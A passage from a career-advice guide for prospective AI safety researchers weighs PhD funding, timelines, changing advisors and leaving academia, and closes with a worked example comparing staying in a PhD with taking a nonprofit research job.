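If the translation grant takes two days a week from the second year on, and the student works 46 weeks a year, the grant takes 368 days over four years, or about a year and seven months of full-time research. The fully funded student can spend all that time on faithfulness. The student with the top-up still has to work on the grant, but can fly to a conference or run a large experiment without asking a sceptical professor for money.

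The difference grows if the student wants to change advisors at the end of the second year. A new advisor would have to find $120,000 to cover the remaining three years of stipend for the student with the top-up, but at most $21,000 in research costs for the fully funded student. Until then, both students rely equally on the translation professor for comments on their drafts.

More than half of the $360,000 for a full fellowship goes to costs that the university would otherwise have paid. If the funder could persuade the university to keep paying its usual share, a fellowship would cost $170,000, and the same money would support two students. Actual awards have often been smaller. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $5.6 million on the 22 fellows it chose from 2019 to 2021 (ten of them in 2020), or about $256,000 each. Students could apply partway through a PhD, so some needed less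 than five years' support.

For the price of one full fellowship, a funder could give nine students the top-up, but the top-up would not release any of them from grant work. Replacing the advisor's share of the stipend for two years would cost $80,000 and free 184 days. The faithfulness student could ask Coefficient Giving for this money, since the translation grant restricts the student's research focus. Before applying, the student should get the professor to agree in writing that the two days a week of translation will stop when the money arrives, and check that the university will let an outside award replace a grant stipend.

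## When to start, change advisor or leave

Even a student with secure funding has to decide whether working with the available advisor is worth several years. The student faces this decision again if the supervision is disappointing, the advisor moves to a company, or the student gets a job offer.

### Whether to start

Adam Gleave recommends a PhD mainly to people who want to become a research lead, someone who generates research ideas, chooses among them and decides how to respond to the results. Gleave and colleagues think AI safety has too few of these people. A research engineer at a company learns faster than a PhD student how to build experiments, but usually carries out other people's ideas. An independent researcher can work on anything, but usually alone and without a mentor. Gleave thinks a PhD provides freedom and at least some mentoring, and has a better track record than most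 alternatives. He points out that most research leads at companies seem to have a PhD.

That may only show how people entered the field in the past. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives two counterexamples, the leads of interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, neither of whom has a graduate degree. One commenter on Gleave's essay had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree and got regular mentoring from a manager there, but warned others not to generalise from such an unusual case. Another commenter thought that five years as a research engineer taught research skills at least as well as most PhDs. Neither side counted how many people tried each route and failed.

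*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that most academic papers never influence anyone who builds AI. People inside a company hear about new safety problems immediately, while academics can spend years on a problem they have convinced themselves is important. The author also repeatedly dropped ideas for lack of computing power, though computing power matters less for work on interpretability or benchmarks.

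The two essays differ sharply on feedback during a PhD. Gleave describes quick verdicts on a student's weekly ideas, while his critic describes projects that drag on for months, with perhaps one meeting a week with a supervisor who may not know the area. Both are probably accurate descriptions of different advisors. Gleave thinks the people around a student matter enormously, and his critic writes that learning is "dominated by whether you have a great mentor". They also agree that students develop judgment by watching their own ideas fail, and that PhDs make many people unhappy.

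Gleave and his critic agree on so much that comparing two specific mentors is more useful than comparing PhDs with jobs. Gleave thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. His critic thinks a PhD can be the best choice for someone who can't get such a job, and adds an advantage that Gleave doesn't mention. A safety organisation would have filled its post with another safety researcher, whereas a PhD place might have gone to someone with no interest in safety.

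*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* makes the more modest argument that people should apply even if they are unsure about going. An application takes a few days to a few weeks of work, and each university charges about $80. Many US deadlines fall on 15 December for a start the following autumn, and an applicant's plans may change by then. One commenter put together applications in two weeks and received an offer.

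This is a reason to apply, but not a reason to accept an offer. The post suggests that people with an offer can wait until September to decide, as long as they tell the advisor they are waiting. Otherwise, the advisor may turn away another applicant in spring and have an empty place in autumn.

### The argument from short timelines

Gleave thinks it takes about five years to become a research lead. He finds this unattractive if transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) will probably arrive within that time. If it is ten years away, the student would still have about five years to use the training.

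A commenter replied that "within ten years" is different from "in about ten years", because AI that arrives within ten years might arrive next year. Another answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good, the degree could be worth doing even if it left them half as much time for that research.

In early 2023, a careers specialist at 80,000 Hours estimated in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* how much value a career would keep if a PhD delayed it by six years. The calculation used a public forecast that gave a 9 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence had already arrived and a 41 per cent chance that it would take more than six years. Dividing 41 by the remaining 91 suggests that the delayed career would keep 45 per cent of its value. The PhD would then be worthwhile if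 it made the later work a bit more than twice as valuable. The specialist didn't trust the forecast, and thought that personal fit mattered much more than timelines.

The same method works with other forecasts. The table uses a constant yearly chance of transformative AI, so a half-life of three years means an even chance that it arrives in the next three years and, if it doesn't, an even chance in the three after that. The last two columns show how many times more valuable each year of work after a five-year PhD would have to be, compared with a year of work without one.

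| Half-life | Chance that it hasn't arrived after five years | Needed if the student produces nothing useful during the PhD | Needed if the student produces half as much as in a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 years | 31% | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 years | 18% | 5.7 times | 3.3 times |

The last column is more realistic for a student who works on safety during the degree. The 80,000 Hours specialist pointed to Alex Turner's thesis and to a paper that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of a PhD. The third column is more realistic for a student who spends five years on translation. The commenter's threefold improvement would justify a PhD in every row except the last. In the three-year row, it would do so only for a student who does useful work during the degree. But the commenter chose that number for the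 sake of argument, and five years in a good job would improve someone's research too.

The table also treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens. A reader of the 2023 post objected that early work is worth more, because the field is growing and some research has to wait for earlier results. The reader estimated that a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade later. The specialist replied that people working just before advanced AI arrives will know much more about what it looks like, and that research leads become more useful as more juniors need direction. The reader accepted that some work gains value over time, but neither could say which effect was larger.

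In September 2026 Frazier reported that the median researcher at OpenAI got the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour. Some of that extra work may be of little use, so OpenAI's research isn't necessarily moving four times as fast. But AI agents still make learning to run experiments a weaker reason to spend five years in training.

The ability to judge which experiments are worth running may become more valuable for a while, because someone has to direct the agents. Students might also learn it faster. If agents cut a six-month test to two months, a student can check three predictions in the time one used to take. But a translation lab can't afford as many agents as OpenAI, and its models will be months behind OpenAI's. Agents may also get good at judging ideas before a student who starts in 2027 finishes in 2032.

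### What a student gains in the first two years

A student who worries about short timelines should consider what a PhD provides early. In the first two years, a student can get close feedback on experiments, finish a paper and earn a reference. The paper helps modestly with jobs. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared authors whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

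Gleave expects PhD students to switch mainly to their own ideas only after a year or two, so most of the training to lead research comes later. US students also spend part of that first year or two in classes. This delay is a serious weakness if AI timelines are short, because the early years mostly teach skills that a good company teaches faster. To reduce the delay, Gleave suggests working as an engineer first and starting the PhD ready for more independence.

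Someone who has already led a project could reasonably try a PhD for two years under a good mentor. A beginner who thinks transformative AI is about three years away should take a research job instead, if they can get one with decent mentoring.

A trial only works if the student is prepared to stop. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is by someone who had decided before starting a PhD to re-evaluate later. When the time came, the writer was unhappy and unproductive, no longer believed in the work's impact, and left. The writer is glad to have left and thinks many more students should quit. People who regret quitting may be less likely to write essays about it, but setting a date in advance to re-evaluate does no harm.

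### Whether to change advisor

A student who wants to quit should first work out whether the problem is the PhD or the advisor. Imagining the same project with a different advisor helps. If that appeals, a new advisor may be enough. If no project with any advisor appeals, changing advisor will only postpone the decision to leave.

One bad month is weak evidence of a lasting problem. It is more worrying if the advisor has cancelled most meetings for a whole term, rejects the student's ideas without giving reasons, or keeps adding grant work after agreeing to limit it. It is also a bad sign if the student has started to hide failed experiments, because the advisor can no longer help with them. One commenter on Gleave's essay had seen advisors do "tremendous damage" to students simply by passing on their own stress and mentoring badly.

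The first step is usually to talk to the advisor directly and make a specific request with a date. A request like "Could we meet for an hour every week until March, and limit translation to two days?" lets both people check whether it was met, whereas "I need more support" is easy to agree to and forget.

If the advisor agrees but lacks the time or knowledge, the student can ask for an additional advisor. This is much less disruptive than changing advisors, because the first advisor usually keeps paying the stipend. If adding an advisor doesn't work, the student can next see the programme director, who will know which professors have room and whether the department can cover a gap in funding. The student should ask at the start of that meeting what the director will keep confidential.

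The formal change comes last, once a new professor has agreed in writing to supervise the thesis and the student knows who will pay. The student can then tell the old advisor that the project has moved towards faithfulness, which the new professor works on. Departments such as Stanford's treat diverging interests as an ordinary reason to change advisor, and giving this reason helps keep the relationship cordial, which matters because the old advisor may still have to write a reference.

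A student whose advisor harasses them, threatens them or asks them to misreport results should skip the first two steps and go to the programme director or the university's complaints office. They should also ask about emergency funding such as MIT's.

The table compares changing advisor with three ways of stopping. It shows what usually applies, but rules differ between universities and countries and can change quickly. International students should talk to their university's international office before they sign anything.

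| Decision | Stipend | Student visa | Unfinished papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change advisor within the programme | Needs a new source if the old advisor's grant paid it | Usually continues, though the university may have to update its records | Agree on authorship and use of the data before moving |
| Take a leave of absence | Usually stops | A long break may end it, and a job may need separate permission | Agree on who finishes them, and check the new employer's rules |
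| Leave with a master's degree | Stops at the end of the degree | Ends, but the degree may help the student qualify for permission to work | Finish before leaving if possible |
| Leave without a degree | Stops | Ends, often with little time to find another visa | Hand over data and code with clear notes |

Many US programmes award a master's degree to doctoral students who have completed enough coursework, sometimes with an exam or a short thesis. Some UK universities let students submit a shorter thesis for a lower research degree. In much of continental Europe, students need a master's degree before they start, so those who leave early gain no new qualification.

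Changing advisor takes time even when everyone behaves well. The student may need a few months to find the new advisor and a few more to start a project that suits them. That can easily be worth it with three years left, but a student with one year left will usually do better to find an outside mentor and finish quickly.

### When the advisor moves to a company

Several professors moved to industry in 2026. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March on academic leave, according to 张. Sanmi Koyejo joined Meta in July, after supervising a Stanford doctoral student who built Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Safety jobs attract professors too. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious prize in mathematics (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*).

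A professor who moves to an AI company may keep supervising PhD students. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep a part-time university post and train students. Some professors told Fortune that these arrangements were as common as ever, but one at New York University thought they had declined.

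Students can't count on an advisor coming back from leave. About 70 per cent of US researchers who moved to industry were still there five years later, according to 爱范儿's account of the Census-linked study described earlier. Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley said it would be really hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students.

The same study found that researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older ones. A new assistant professor may therefore be a riskier choice of advisor than an established professor, though new professors often have more time for students.

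An advisor's move to industry can also disrupt joint papers. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* found that researchers wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average after moving permanently to industry. Its data end in 2021, when companies were less secretive about their models. A student with a half-finished paper should try to submit it before the advisor starts at the company, since the employer may want to review it after that.

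As soon as a student hears that their advisor is moving, they should ask when the move starts, who will sign forms and who will pay the stipend. The university often holds the grant and may be able to put another professor in charge of it, but the funder may have to agree. The student should also ask for a reference letter while the advisor still remembers the work in detail.

The student needs a principal advisor who is still at the university, even if the departing advisor promises to keep reading drafts, because someone has to attend committee meetings and argue for the student when money is short. The former advisor can become a co-advisor if the university and the company both allow it.

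An advisor's departure can give a student whose interests never matched the advisor's a chance to find a better fit. The department has to find a replacement anyway, and nobody will take the change as a complaint. If the translation professor leaves, the student working on faithfulness could ask for an advisor who studies how models reason.

### What leaving does to the next student

A student who leaves a PhD for a job can make it harder for others to get a place. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says that students are free to leave a PhD, but warns that dropping out may upset the advisor and harm the safety community. Its author thinks this problem is common among highly driven people in general.

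No one seems to have measured the effect, but in September 2025 The Information reported that Naomi Saphra, then about to start as a professor at Boston University, would weigh both applicants' qualifications and how likely they were to stay rather than quickly leave for a company. This applied to AI applicants generally. In a translation lab that has had only one safety-focused student, however, the professor's opinion of such students will depend almost entirely on that one.

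The professor's annoyance would be understandable. A student who leaves after two years takes away a lot of training just as it starts to benefit the lab, and may leave grant work that nobody else knows how to finish. Still, it would be a mistake to spend three more years in a bad position to protect the reputation of people the student has never met.

A student can limit the damage of leaving early by telling the advisor at the start about any plan to reassess after two years. When leaving, they can give a term's notice, finish the paper closest to completion and write instructions for the code. A professor who got two papers and fair warning may well take another safety-focused student.

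### A second-year student with a job offer

Suppose the faithfulness student is in the autumn of their second year in a five-year US PhD. The translation professor meets the student for an hour every week and is good at spotting flaws in experiments, but has no view on AI risk. Work for the grant takes two days of the student's week. An outside safety researcher reads a draft once a month.

A safety nonprofit offers the student a research job starting next summer. The manager has led several well-regarded safety projects and promises an hour of supervision a week. The student would work on the manager's project and, after the first six months, have one day a week for their own ideas. The university allows a year's leave, and the professor would take the student back. The student's visa, if they need one, permits the job.

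| In the next year, assuming 46 working weeks | Stay | Take the job |
|---|---|---|
| Days on safety research | 138 | 230 |
| Days on the student's own ideas | 138 | 23 |
| Hours with a mentor who can judge methods | 46 | 46 |
| Hours with a mentor who can judge importance for safety | about 12 | 46 |

By next summer the student will have practised running experiments for almost two years, but with little help judging which ones matter. The job would provide much more of that help, so the student should take a leave of absence from the PhD to do it. Before going, they should submit the current paper and complete the requirements for a master's degree. Eight months into the job, they can compare what the manager promised with what happened and tell the professor whether they are coming back.

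This choice depends heavily on the manager. The student should stay if the manager is leaving, or if current staff say the weekly meetings rarely happen. They should also stay if a safety professor in the department offers to supervise and fund them, because they could get help judging what is important without giving up 115 days a year of work on their own ideas.

An outside award that replaced the grant stipend could also reverse the decision. The student could then spend all 230 days on faithfulness and ask the safety researcher to meet every week. If the researcher agreed, the PhD would be at least as good as the job.

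If the university refused the leave, the student would have to choose between the job and the degree. A student who wants to become a professor needs the PhD and should turn the job down, but one who wants to work at a safety organisation probably doesn't need it and could leave with the master's. Timelines matter most in this case. Waiting three more years to finish would be hard to justify if the half-life were two years, but if it were ten, the student could finish the PhD and apply for a similar job afterwards.
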